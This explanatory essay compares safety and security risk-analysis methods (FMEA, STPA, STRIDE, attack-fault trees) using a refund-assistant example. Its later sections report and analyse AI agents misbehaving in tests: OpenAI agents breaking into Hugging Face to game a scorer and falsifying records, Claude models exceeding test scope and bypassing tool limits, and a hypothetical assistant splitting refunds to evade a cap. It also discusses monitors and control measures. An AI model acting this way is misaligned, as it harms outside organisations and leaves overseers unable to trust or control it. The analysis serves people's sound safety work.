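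Testing helps, but showing that an error rate is low takes many tests. Suppose the company runs 1,000 old emails through the assistant and finds no wrong accounts. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test can't comfortably rule out that rate. Equally strong evidence against an error rate of 0.02% (one in 5,000) would require about 15,000 emails without an error.

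As with FMEA's occurrence scores, the result would hold only for emails like those tested. Khlaaf and colleagues found that whether Codex produced correct code often depended on a single word in the prompt. Models have improved a lot since 2022, but the company still can't test every way of asking for a refund, and the assistant may misunderstand customers who write unusual emails.

When data are missing, analysts usually ask experts for estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may overestimate the likelihood of a recent, highly publicised failure compared with less dramatic, more common ones. Their estimates are also hard to check. If an expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and nothing happens for five years, the estimate could still be right, or ten times too high.

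Suitable experts are scarce as well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a set of models of how much AI helps cybercriminals. The researchers consulted human experts about that help for only one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, they used language models to simulate the expert panel.

They also warn about rare, enormous losses. Suppose 999 attacks in a thousand cost the refund company $200 each, but one exposes its whole customer database and costs $5 million. The average is about $5,200 per attack, and almost all of it comes from an event that the company has probably never experienced. An expert who thinks of a typical attack will miss the rare one. The average isn't much help to managers either, who may prefer to know the chance of losing more than the company can afford.

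One response is to ask for less precision. Jackson and colleagues describe a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI in which assessors choose a probability band instead of an exact figure and document their assumptions and uncertainty. The refund company could write "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, if the model stays the same". Its staff would then know to reconsider the estimate when the model changes.

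American military engineers use a simpler convention for software in fault trees. If they have no evidence for a lower figure, they set the probability of a software error to 1. For the refund assistant, this means assuming that it always picks the wrong account, so the probability of a wrong payment is 1 × 0.02 = 0.02. That figure is far too high for accidents, but it is right for an attacker who can force the assistant to make the first mistake. A company that used it to decide how good its check must be would also be prepared for this attacker, provided that his email can't deceive the check as well.

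## Analysing safety and security together

The refund company now has a list of hazards and a list of threats, with a rating for each entry. Some risks can still be missing from both lists because they arise only when an attack combines with a safety problem, or when a measure against a hazard makes a threat worse, or vice versa.

An attack can trigger a hazard. In the FMEA, the assistant sends the same payment twice if the payment system answers slowly. In the STRIDE analysis, someone floods the company with messages and honest customers get no answer. Such a flood could also slow the payment system and make the assistant pay hundreds of customers twice. Neither team noticed this, because the safety analysts didn't ask who might slow the payment system on purpose and the security analysts were thinking about customers who wait.

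A safety feature can create a security vulnerability. Suppose that, because customers often mistype order numbers, the assistant responds to an unknown number with the closest matches and the buyers' names. This prevents refunds on the wrong order, but it also lets a stranger collect names by entering made-up numbers. Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues, in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*, give a larger example in which internet-connected devices help engineers monitor a power plant's safety, but hackers can get in through the devices' many access points.

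A measure for safety or security can also weaken the other. If the company blocks an account after three failed attempts, anyone who knows Maria Santos's email address can fail three times in her name and stop her claiming a refund. In hospitals, passwords protect patients' records but hinder staff during emergencies. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, mentions encryption, which takes time and can delay a safety message past its deadline.

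Researchers call this kind of conflict antagonism, and their usual example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. Safety and security can also reinforce each other, as when a fire door slows both flames and burglars. In other cases, one depends on the other. For example, a lock can't keep burglars out if it breaks when someone turns the key. Safety and security can also have no effect on each other.

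### When the fraud check is down

Suppose a separate program checks every refund for fraud, and it stops working at two in the morning. The assistant can either stop paying refunds or continue without the check.

If the assistant stops when the check crashes, honest customers wait for their money, and some may need it for rent. If it carries on, a thief who knows how to crash the check can collect refunds until somebody repairs it. A safety analyst might therefore want the assistant to carry on, while a security analyst might want it to stop. But stopping also creates a security problem, because anyone with a grudge can halt all refunds by crashing the check. Carrying on without the check may also be unsafe for customers if it normally catches honest mix-ups between accounts.

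The company could let the assistant carry on within limits. It might refund only the card that paid for the order, pay out no more than $2,000 in total, and leave everything else to a clerk. At $40 each, that covers 50 refunds, or a little over an hour of ordinary requests. The card rule stops the stranger who never bought anything, but not the customer who lies about her kettle. The $2,000 cap limits the loss whether the check broke down by itself or someone crashed it, which is useful because nobody is likely to know which happened at two in the morning. A thief could use up the $2,000 in minutes, and honest customers would then have to wait for a clerk.

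### Adding an attacker to STPA and FMEA

Most joint methods extend a method from one field to cover the other. STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson proposed in 2013, differs from STPA only in the last step, when analysts ask how an unsafe command could occur. In STPA-Sec, they also consider people who might cause it deliberately.

In the example of the broken lamp that the company paid for twice, this step adds a thief who deliberately both phones and emails to be paid twice. The argument for considering attackers this late is that a company controls its own system but not its attackers, so it should first identify the states the system has to avoid.

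The company still has to consider intent when it designs the remedy. Suppose the assistant checks a list of the day's phone refunds before it pays, and the list identifies customers by email address. That works for honest customers, but a thief can write from a second address. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) adds that the analysis is manual and depends on people who know the system well.

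Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) similarly extends FMEA to security. In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues match each part of an accident to a part of an attack and take their list of threat modes from STRIDE.

| In an accident | In an attack | Example from the refund assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure cause | Vulnerability | The assistant looks up accounts by name alone |
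| Random event | Threat agent | A man opens an account as Maria Santos |
| Failure mode | Threat mode | He passes for her (spoofing) |
| Failure effect | Threat effect | Her refund goes to him |

One table now lists both versions of the Maria Santos problem with the weakness they share, so an analyst can see that one repair would deal with both.

Schmittner and colleagues tried FMVEA on an engine test stand, where an attacker pretends to be one of the measuring devices. They rate the effect of intercepting changes to the settings as catastrophic, because the devices could then make incompatible demands and destroy the engine and the stand. They rate the effect of stealing login details as insignificant because it causes no immediate danger, although they point out that the attacker could use the details for further attacks.

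That rating shows a weakness of the method, which considers one cause at a time and can overlook attacks with several stages. At the refund company, for example, a clerk's stolen password does no damage until the thief uses it to approve a payment.

FMVEA also can't reliably rank accidents and attacks together. It estimates the probability of an attack by adding four scores: the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how reachable the system is, and how familiar it is. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated these totals against failure rates. They cite an experiment in which decoy industrial systems attracted 39 attacks in 28 days, but warn against using such figures in calculations.

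*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) builds on the hazard analysis that car makers already do. It uses STRIDE to find threats, classifies how likely each one is, and works out how a successful attack would affect the car's safety. The classification helps engineers decide how many countermeasures they need.

If the company applied this approach to the refund assistant, some threats could rank much higher. Revealing a customer's address costs the company almost nothing, but she could be killed if the person who asked is her violent former partner. But a gang that takes $49 at a time endangers nobody, so the company would neglect that threat if it rated threats only by their effect on safety. It would need to rate financial loss as well.

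### An attack-fault tree for a double refund

An attack-fault tree shows accidents and attacks as causes of the same unwanted event. In the simplest kind, analysts replace one basic event in a fault tree with an attack tree. Nicoletti and colleagues did this for a water network. They expanded a single event called "Threat" in the original tree into the steps of a contamination attack, including stealing a user's login details and changing the chemicals in the water.

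Here is a small tree for the refund company. The unwanted event is at the top, and the words in brackets show whether the event on that line requires all the causes below it or any one of them.

- The company refunds the same purchase twice (all)
  - The payment system doesn't compare refunds with earlier ones
  - The payment system receives a second request for the same refund (any)
    - The assistant repeats its own request (all)
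      - The assistant tries again whenever it gets no reply
      - The payment system is slow (any)
        - A server develops a fault: accident
        - Someone floods the system: attack
    - The assistant pays after a clerk has paid (all)
      - Phone refunds reach the records only at midnight
      - The customer claims by email and by phone on one day (any)
        - She got no answer to her email: accident
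        - He knows about the delay: attack

The tree has four minimal cut sets, two containing an accident and two an attack. All four include the missing comparison, so adding that comparison to the system would block every route. Updating the records immediately would block two routes, and a filter against floods would block only one. Separate safety and security teams might have bought a more reliable server and a flood filter, but the company would still have paid twice for the lamp.

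Analysts need to be careful when they add probabilities to the trees because, as Stoelinga and colleagues explain, "any one of them" has different meanings in fault trees and attack trees. Suppose two independent causes have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. In a fault tree, the result is the probability that at least one happens, which is 0.44. In an attack tree, analysts usually assume that the attacker picks the better route, which gives 0.3. If the attacker can try both, 0.44 may be right there too. Software can't determine which figure applies, so analysts have to decide what the attacker can do before they run the calculation.

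The tree also omits a conflict between preventing double refunds and paying valid claims. If the payment system rejects any second refund on the same purchase, a customer who finds a second broken cup a day after claiming for the first is denied a valid refund. In this tree, the absence of the comparison that prevents double refunds is a cause of harm. To show that its presence can also cause harm, the analysts need another tree, headed "the company refuses a valid claim".

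### What the joint models leave out

Kolb and colleagues compared 14 kinds of joint model, seven of which combine fault trees with attack trees. Ordinary fault and attack trees have no symbol for "not", so they can't represent a conflict like the one over the broken cup. Some joint models add that symbol or get the same effect in another way. Five of the 14 can represent all four relations between safety and security.

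None of the 14 introduced a new symbol for these interactions or a new way to measure them. *Model-Based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (Nicoletti, Peppelman and colleagues, 2023), the final version of the survey, keeps both findings and calls the nature of the interaction "still ill-understood". It also finds no large case studies. The biggest attack-fault tree in the 2021 version had 24 gates, compared with six in the tree for the double refund.

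The lack of measurement probably matters more to a manager than the missing symbols, since "not" is enough to represent the broken cup. Suppose a strict comparison prevents 20 double refunds a month but rejects 15 valid claims, while one that also includes the item prevents 18 double refunds and rejects only one valid claim. Neither is better on both counts, so the manager has to decide whether two more double refunds are worse than 14 more rejected valid claims. Kolb and colleagues point out that existing methods are adequate for studying such trade-offs between safety and security, but found that researchers hadn't used them for this.

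### Tests on a satellite service and a drone

In *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025) worked with Ascentio Technologies, an Argentine company developing a cloud service for communicating with satellites. They added defences to an attack-fault tree and asked which cut sets each defence would remove.

The researchers' table lists 22 cut sets, six of which have no defence. This is useful to know even without probabilities, which the researchers didn't have. One defence deals with a software bug and also helps against an attack, though it stops the attack only in combination with another defence. A safety team that considered only the bug would have undervalued that defence.

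The table also seems to contain a mistake. It lists an event abbreviated "HE" as sufficient by itself to cause the failure, and then lists a set containing "HE" and two other events. If both entries refer to the same event, the larger set isn't minimal, because the other two events aren't needed. This matters because Soltani and colleagues use the larger set as an example of why accidents and attacks need joint analysis. The study shows that a company can draw such a tree for a real product, but it doesn't test whether the defences work or whether separate teams would have found less.

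Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, automated much of the work with a set of programs called SAFT-GT. People draw the fault trees, and the programs look up known vulnerabilities in the system's software and attach attacks that could cause the failures. In a test on a laboratory drone, SAFT-GT searched a database of about 272,400 vulnerabilities and found 77 that affected relevant parts of the system. The largest resulting tree had 814 gates, and a full run took about 15 minutes.

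This is far more than the 24 gates in the survey, but false matches from a text search inflate the trees. Pekaric and colleagues kept these matches partly to show that the programs could handle unrealistically large trees. They use the calculated time to failure only to compare configurations, because researchers still disagree about how to combine random failures with deliberate attacks.

Seven researchers attended a two-hour workshop about SAFT-GT. Overall, six rated SAFT-GT relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable and the other six were neutral. None of them had used it, and they knew more about safety than security. One participant doubted the calculated figures because many successful attacks are never publicly recorded.

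The refund company would have the same difficulty. SAFT-GT could find a published weakness in a software library, but vulnerability databases have no entry for the wording of the $200 email. SAFT-GT also covers only attacks that make the system fail, so it might not cover an assistant that reveals addresses while issuing every refund correctly.

### Few joint analyses of language-model systems

So far, few published analyses of systems built on language models cover safety and security together. Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 covers either hazards, usually with STPA, or threats, usually with STRIDE or a catalogue of attacks.

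*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to a joint approach, since it draws on the STPA handbook and on security research on permissions and information flow. STPA can establish that the refund assistant must not pay a claim twice, and permissions and information-flow rules can stop a stranger's email from determining where the money goes.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a hazard analysis tool built on a language model. The tool's controllers include the model, the programs that validate its answers, a vote among several runs, a gate that controls which results leave the tool, and an engineer on call. The refund company has a similar chain, from the model through the checks to the clerk. An analyst using STPA-Sec would also ask who could deceive each controller.

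The older joint methods need some adaptation before they can be used on language models. FMVEA covers only single causes, but a successful prompt injection may need a particular email, an excessive permission and a weak check. An attack-fault tree can show that combination, but only if the analysts can list the events in advance.

### One process or two

Lin and colleagues want a single framework for managing AI risks, with teams that include AI developers, safety and security engineers, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists. The main argument for joint work is that it can reveal conflicts early. Lisova and colleagues, who reviewed 33 papers on joint analysis, observe that engineers have to repeat more work the later they discover that two solutions are incompatible. For example, if the safety team trains every clerk to carry on during an outage, and the two teams then discover that the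 security team has programmed the assistant to stop, one of them may have to redo its work.

There are also good reasons to keep the processes separate. Stoelinga and colleagues note that safety engineers often settle a design before anyone uses the system, while security engineers have to keep responding to new vulnerabilities. In a single process, every urgent security fix might have to wait for a full safety review, or the review might become a formality because there are so many fixes.

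Car makers have traditionally had separate teams do the safety and security analyses, according to *Threat/Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2021), which proposes a way to align the two. The fortiss white paper *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* explains that security engineers need safety engineers to tell them which catastrophic events are possible and what can trigger them. The refund company could agree on a few such exchanges of information.

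| When | What the teams exchange |
| --- | --- |
| Before they start | One diagram of the system and one list of losses |
| After each search | Unsafe commands, so that security can ask who might cause them; threats, so that safety can ask whom they would hurt |
| Before either adds a measure | The design, so that the other team can look for side effects |
| After a change | A notice of what changed, such as a new model version |

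The second exchange would have exposed the flood that causes double refunds, and the third would have exposed the block that lets a stranger lock Maria Santos out.

Secrecy is a problem whether the processes are joint or separate, because the openness that helps prevent accidents can also help attackers. If the company warns all its clerks that phone refunds reach the records only at midnight, they can avoid paying honest customers twice, but they also learn how to help a friend collect two refunds. In a joint process, more people can read the shared file, which shows how to steal from the company. With separate processes, the security team may keep the delay to itself, so accidental double refunds continue.

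The company can reduce this problem by sharing the rule but restricting access to the reason for it. Clerks need to know that they must mark an email claim as closed when they refund it by phone, but not what happens if they forget. This works less well when people have to understand a danger to recognise it. Clerks also tend to skip steps that seem pointless.

Lisova and colleagues classify the published methods as joint or parallel, but don't measure which finds more problems, so the choice depends mostly on the organisation. A refund company with three engineers has little reason to run separate safety and security processes, although one engineer should argue the attacker's side. A car maker with separate standards, specialists and approvals would probably do better to keep both processes and enforce the exchanges between them. Either way, somebody with authority over both safety and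 security has to decide in advance what the assistant does when the fraud check fails.

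## Misuse by authorised users and attacks by AI agents

The joint methods still classify causes as accidents or attacks, depending on whether somebody meant harm. Two kinds of case don't fit this division well. An authorised user can get a system's help with a crime without breaking into anything, and an AI agent can break into another company's computers without anyone asking it to.

For the first kind, suppose that customers often email the refund company to say when they will be away, so that parcels don't sit on the doorstep. A clerk asks the assistant which customers in Elm Road are away this week, and gives the list to a friend who burgles houses. The clerk's job allows him to read all these emails. The assistant has worked exactly as the company intended, and the clerk hasn't stolen a password or tricked it.

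### Where misuse belongs

Lin and colleagues divide misuse by intent. They count a patient's reliance on a chatbot's wrong medical advice as a safety matter, and deliberately getting a chatbot to write malicious code as a security matter. The clerk would therefore come under security, but their definition of AI security covers attacks on a system's "data, algorithms, or operations", and the clerk attacks none of these. Their summary of chatbot risks also puts deliberate misuse to produce malicious code under security, but puts keeping the model from giving inherently harmful instructions under safety, so one request could belong under both.

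The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report avoids this by counting malicious use as a safety matter. It reserves "security" for resilience to "technical interference", in a definition that Lin and colleagues quote, and the clerk does not interfere with the system. The drawback is that this puts the burglar's list in the same category as the mix-up between the two Marias, although a better account lookup would fix the mix-up but would not stop a dishonest clerk.

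Security practitioners disagree about whether misuse by authorised users is a security problem. Those who limit security to outside threats would exclude the clerk, but most security teams would recognise him as an insider, someone who uses legitimate access to harm the organisation or its customers. Lin and colleagues also count malicious insiders as adversaries.

AI companies sometimes sort risks by who or what initiates them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in a report on the risks of Anthropic's models, distinguish high-stakes human misuse from risks that begin with the model's own behaviour. Anthropic also separated theft from misuse in its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, with one set of measures to make the model's weights harder to steal and another to limit its use for making weapons. These distinctions seem more useful to an analyst than a single label because each kind of risk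 needs a different check. The company has to guard the weights against theft, examine what users ask for, and monitor what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

### Misuse cases

Analysts using the methods in the earlier sections could easily overlook the clerk as a threat. An STPA team would probably assume that clerks want customers to get their parcels. An analyst using the STRIDE checklist would ask whether the assistant can reveal information to someone who shouldn't have it, but the clerk is supposed to have it.

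Software engineers often describe what a system is for in "use cases", short accounts of who wants something and how the system helps. To write a misuse case, they take a use case, change the person's aim to a harmful one, and ask whether the system would still help. They then look for a measure that blocks the misuse without ruining the ordinary use.

| | Use case | Misuse case |
| --- | --- | --- |
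| Who | A clerk who plans deliveries | A clerk whose friend burgles houses |
| Aim | Keep parcels off empty doorsteps | Find empty houses |
| Request | Which customers in Elm Road are away this week? | Which customers in Elm Road are away this week? |
| Result | New delivery dates | Burglaries |

The two requests are identical, so a filter on the wording can't tell them apart. The company could have the assistant move the deliveries itself, so that no clerk sees a list, or let clerks ask only about a parcel due that day. Either measure keeps the legitimate use. An analyst looking for faults in the assistant would have no reason to suggest them.

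Biology has the same problem with much higher stakes. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, a comment on Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, points out that most advanced biological knowledge has legitimate applications. A question that helps someone develop a vaccine may also help someone spread a disease. The comment quotes Anthropic's report, which says "it is often difficult to distinguish between" beneficial and harmful uses. A provider therefore has to look for evidence outside the request, such as who is asking and what else they have asked, or refuse some honest researchers.

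The Nuclear Threat Initiative finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse in every case it described, but Anthropic could only describe cases it had detected.

### How much the system adds

Once analysts have a misuse case, they need to know how much the system adds to what a person could already do, which is usually called uplift. The dishonest clerk, for example, could have read the emails himself.

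Researchers can measure uplift by giving two similar groups the same task, letting only one group use the model, and comparing their success rates. If a fraction *p*₁ succeeds with the model and *p*₀ without it, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. For dangerous tasks, researchers have to use a harmless substitute, and their volunteers may differ from criminals in skill and patience.

Such a trial also leaves out the people who would never have tried without the model. If *n*₀ people attempt the crime without it and *n*₁ with it, the number of extra successes is

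*n*₁*p*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀.

Suppose that, across all the companies with an assistant like this one, two clerks a year would search thousands of emails by hand for empty houses without it, and one would succeed. With the assistant, ten clerks ask, and nine get a useful list. In a trial, the success rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, an uplift of 0.4. Applying that uplift to the original two clerks gives 0.8 extra successes a year, but the true increase is eight, mostly because the assistant makes the crime easy enough to tempt eight more people.

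Uplift also depends on what people could use instead. If five providers offer models that give the same help, withdrawing any one changes almost nothing. Each provider can then truthfully say that its own model adds very little, even though withdrawing all five could make a large difference. A provider that compares its model only with its competitors' models will miss this combined effect, so it should also estimate what people could do without any such model.

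### What OpenAI's agents did

The second kind of case is an attack with no person behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the models without the full safeguards of its public products because it wanted to measure what they could do. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and obtained some private data by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

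On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

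The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident, but METR found that the agents needed the answers less than this suggests. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. However, some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness.

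METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model assigned these labels and the investigators had no time to check them carefully, so the order of the motives is more trustworthy than the percentages. The two accounts also overlap, because OpenAI describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face because of the scorer days after they had found the flag.

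OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. It didn't include the check that worried the agents, so they could have passed by submitting what they had on the first evening.

The agents' reasoning also shows that they had not mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that concluded otherwise. A few refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could politely email a dataset's owner to request access, but a fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, but none did.

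### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic has reported several cases of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
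- using link-shortening services to get round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the incidents it disclosed earlier. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

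Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the earlier incidents. In four hacking exercises, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. Their behaviour is very different from that of an agent that writes down that a target is out of bounds and then attacks it.

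The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access in one of its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

### Alignment failure or security failure

The three tests from the first section don't settle whether this was a safety failure or a security failure. The security company SecureLayer7 quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying that his company strongly believes there was "no malicious intent". This makes the break-in a safety matter under the intent test. Under the direction test, it was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system harmed somebody else, and a security failure for Hugging Face, which had an intruder. The third test depends on whether an adversary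 chose the failure, and whether an agent can be an adversary is disputed.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how two communities reacted to the attack. Many AI safety researchers saw a crisis of alignment. They expect worse incidents as agents become more capable, because they expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Many security practitioners saw companies that hadn't taken basic precautions, and didn't think the attack showed that AI had reached a new level of hacking skill.

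Good evidence supports the alignment reading. The agents recorded that the attack was out of scope but continued. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task and shared data with each other without permission. Training had reinforced some of this probing, so the behaviour didn't come only from an unlucky test.

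There is also good evidence for the security reading. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Instead, it learned of its role about a week afterwards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruders.

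Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two. They regard the incidents as primarily a security problem and say that known methods of control would have prevented this one. By control they mean security that limits what an AI agent can do even if its aims are wrong. But they don't think companies can simply apply 30-year-old security methods, because nobody has worked out how to control increasingly capable agents. They want more research on control, usable tools, and organisational changes that get companies to adopt them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They expect additional spending on control to achieve more than additional spending on alignment.

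The agents' behaviour and the failure of monitoring both caused the incident. Agents that stayed within their task would not have attacked Hugging Face, and working monitors could have stopped those that did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that steps in when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

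OpenAI later tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. This result is hard to assign to either side. Existing safeguards had a large effect, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 700 would otherwise attack, a 100-fold reduction would still leave seven, and one agent that finds a way out can tell the others.

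The more important disagreement is about whether control will keep working. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. METR's findings partly support this, since agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from people. However, about 7% of the records that METR examined contained entries that the agents had falsified. METR saw only small tests of falsification, but couldn't rule out that it had missed larger ones. Monitoring depends on truthful records, so the falsified entries are a good reason to take the safety researchers' worry seriously, even if better monitoring would have been enough in July.

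### The incident as an unsafe command

An STPA of the evaluation would treat the agents as controllers, along with the people who started and stopped them. One hazard is that agents with hacking skills can act on systems whose owners never agreed to a test. The unsafe commands include these:

| Controller | Unsafe command | Missing or wrong information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Attacks Hugging Face | A false belief about what the scorer checks |
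| Agent | Never gives up an impossible exercise | Nothing tells it that stopping is acceptable |
| Managers | Restart the evaluations in early July | They don't understand the significance of messages between agents that another team saw in late May |
| Security team | Stops the evaluations on 19 July, a week after the worst of the attack | No monitor is reading the agents' reasoning |

The second row is probably the most useful. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and at least some of these were impossible because the weakness in question couldn't produce the flag. According to OpenAI, 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. The company could therefore have removed much of the pressure to cheat by accepting "this can't be done" as an answer. It now trains models to recognise broken tasks and either ask for clarification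 or stop.

In the last two rows, people lacked information that the company already had or could have collected. OpenAI has since told the people who respond to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has therefore decided in advance what happens when nobody is sure, just as the refund company has to decide what happens when its fraud check is broken.

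STPA fits Anthropic's misconfigured exercises even better. In STPA, a controller acts on a picture of the system it controls, and accidents often begin when that picture is wrong. Claude's instructions described a simulation, so its picture was wrong from the start. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of incidents, similarly classes these cases as a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. (A program wrote this explanation, and the entry doesn't represent the OECD's official view.)

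The analysis is less good at predicting what an agent does after someone fixes a fault. OpenAI's engineers responded to an outage in early July by closing one route and rebuilding the affected server, which also wiped an earlier message board. Within days, agents in the restarted evaluations had set up another message board. An analyst who treats each unsafe command as something to fix might have considered the matter closed after the rebuild. STPA also prompts analysts to ask whether feedback is missing or late, but they could easily forget to ask whether the agent has falsified it.

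### The agent as an insider

An analyst can instead treat the agent as an insider adversary. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) describes agents that can behave "less like a tool and more like an autonomous intrusion path". A risk report by Anthropic analyses the company's models similarly. Its "threat model" is an AI model that uses its powerful access inside an organisation to exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

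As with the refund company's attackers, the analyst writes down the agent's aim, access and knowledge, and doesn't have to decide whether it is malicious. For the agents in July, the aim was a passing score on exercises that couldn't be passed honestly. They had access to OpenAI's research systems and, in some cases, several days to work. Their knowledge included how the published benchmark scored its exercises.

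This description leads to some questions that the STPA might not raise. Can the agent change the records that people will use to judge it? Can it pass what it learns to other agents? If engineers close one route, which will it try next? The answers are reasons to prefer defences that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as keeping the records where the agent can't reach them and separating agents so that one discovery doesn't lead to 700 attacks.

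The comparison with a human insider can also mislead. Companies deter employees with the threat of dismissal and prosecution, which means little to an agent. An attack tree assumes that attackers avoid routes that aren't worth the effort, but these agents spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores. Some risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others, which an analyst would have ruled out by assuming that every attacker protects its own interests. In one case that METR describes, agents pressed another to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it agreed after reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero.

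The main weakness of the insider analysis is that it takes the agents' aims as given. It would have led OpenAI to contain the agents more securely, but not to ask why 198 exercises had no acceptable ending. It also assumes that every agent is hostile, although some declined to take part. Whatever made those agents refuse is worth understanding and strengthening, but this assumption gives analysts no reason to look for it. In the Anthropic exercises with the wrong instructions, analysts using this approach would at best discover the internet connection. They could miss that a truthful instruction might have prevented the problem.

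### Whether adaptation can replace intent

If the insider analysis is useful for an agent that nobody set against its owner, intent can't be the only reason to use threat modelling. Analysts could instead model something as a threat if it adapts its behaviour to get round defences.

The refund assistant can illustrate this even when nobody has hacked it. Suppose it can refund up to $50 without a clerk's approval, and the company rates it by how many cases it closes. An honest customer is owed $90. Instead of asking a clerk, the assistant issues two refunds of $45. Nobody meant harm or sent a hostile email, but the assistant got around the limit the way a fraudster who knew about it would. A company that expected only random errors would not have planned for this.

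Adaptation can be measured without deciding what an agent intends. Engineers can block one route, count the attempts they have blocked, and see how many extra attempts appear elsewhere. The displacement is

*D* = extra attempts by other routes ÷ attempts blocked.

Noise on a line has a displacement of zero, because catching it with a checksum doesn't cause new errors elsewhere. If the company blocks 100 split refunds a week and finds 60 new workarounds, the displacement is 0.6. If the workarounds succeed as often and cost as much as the split refunds did, the block has removed only 40% of the harm. A fault tree calculation would count all 100 as prevented, because it assumes that the other causes stay the same.

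The test also divides Anthropic's October cases sensibly. Claude got round a limit when it used link-shortening services or reached data behind a token or a fee. Submitting a sensitive form does not necessarily involve getting round a limit, so an analyst could start with the ordinary question of which commands are unsafe in which circumstances.

The best objection to replacing intent with adaptation as the test is the case of the clerk with the burglar friend. He plainly means harm, but he doesn't get round any defence, because the company has given him permission to ask. The test would leave his case out of the threat model, along with much of the misuse that safeguards are meant to prevent. He would probably adapt if the company blocked his request, for instance by asking about one house at a time. But the company can't observe this before it has a defence, and the only reason to expect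 it is that he wants something the defence would block. A defender of the test who relies on this prediction is therefore still judging his intent.

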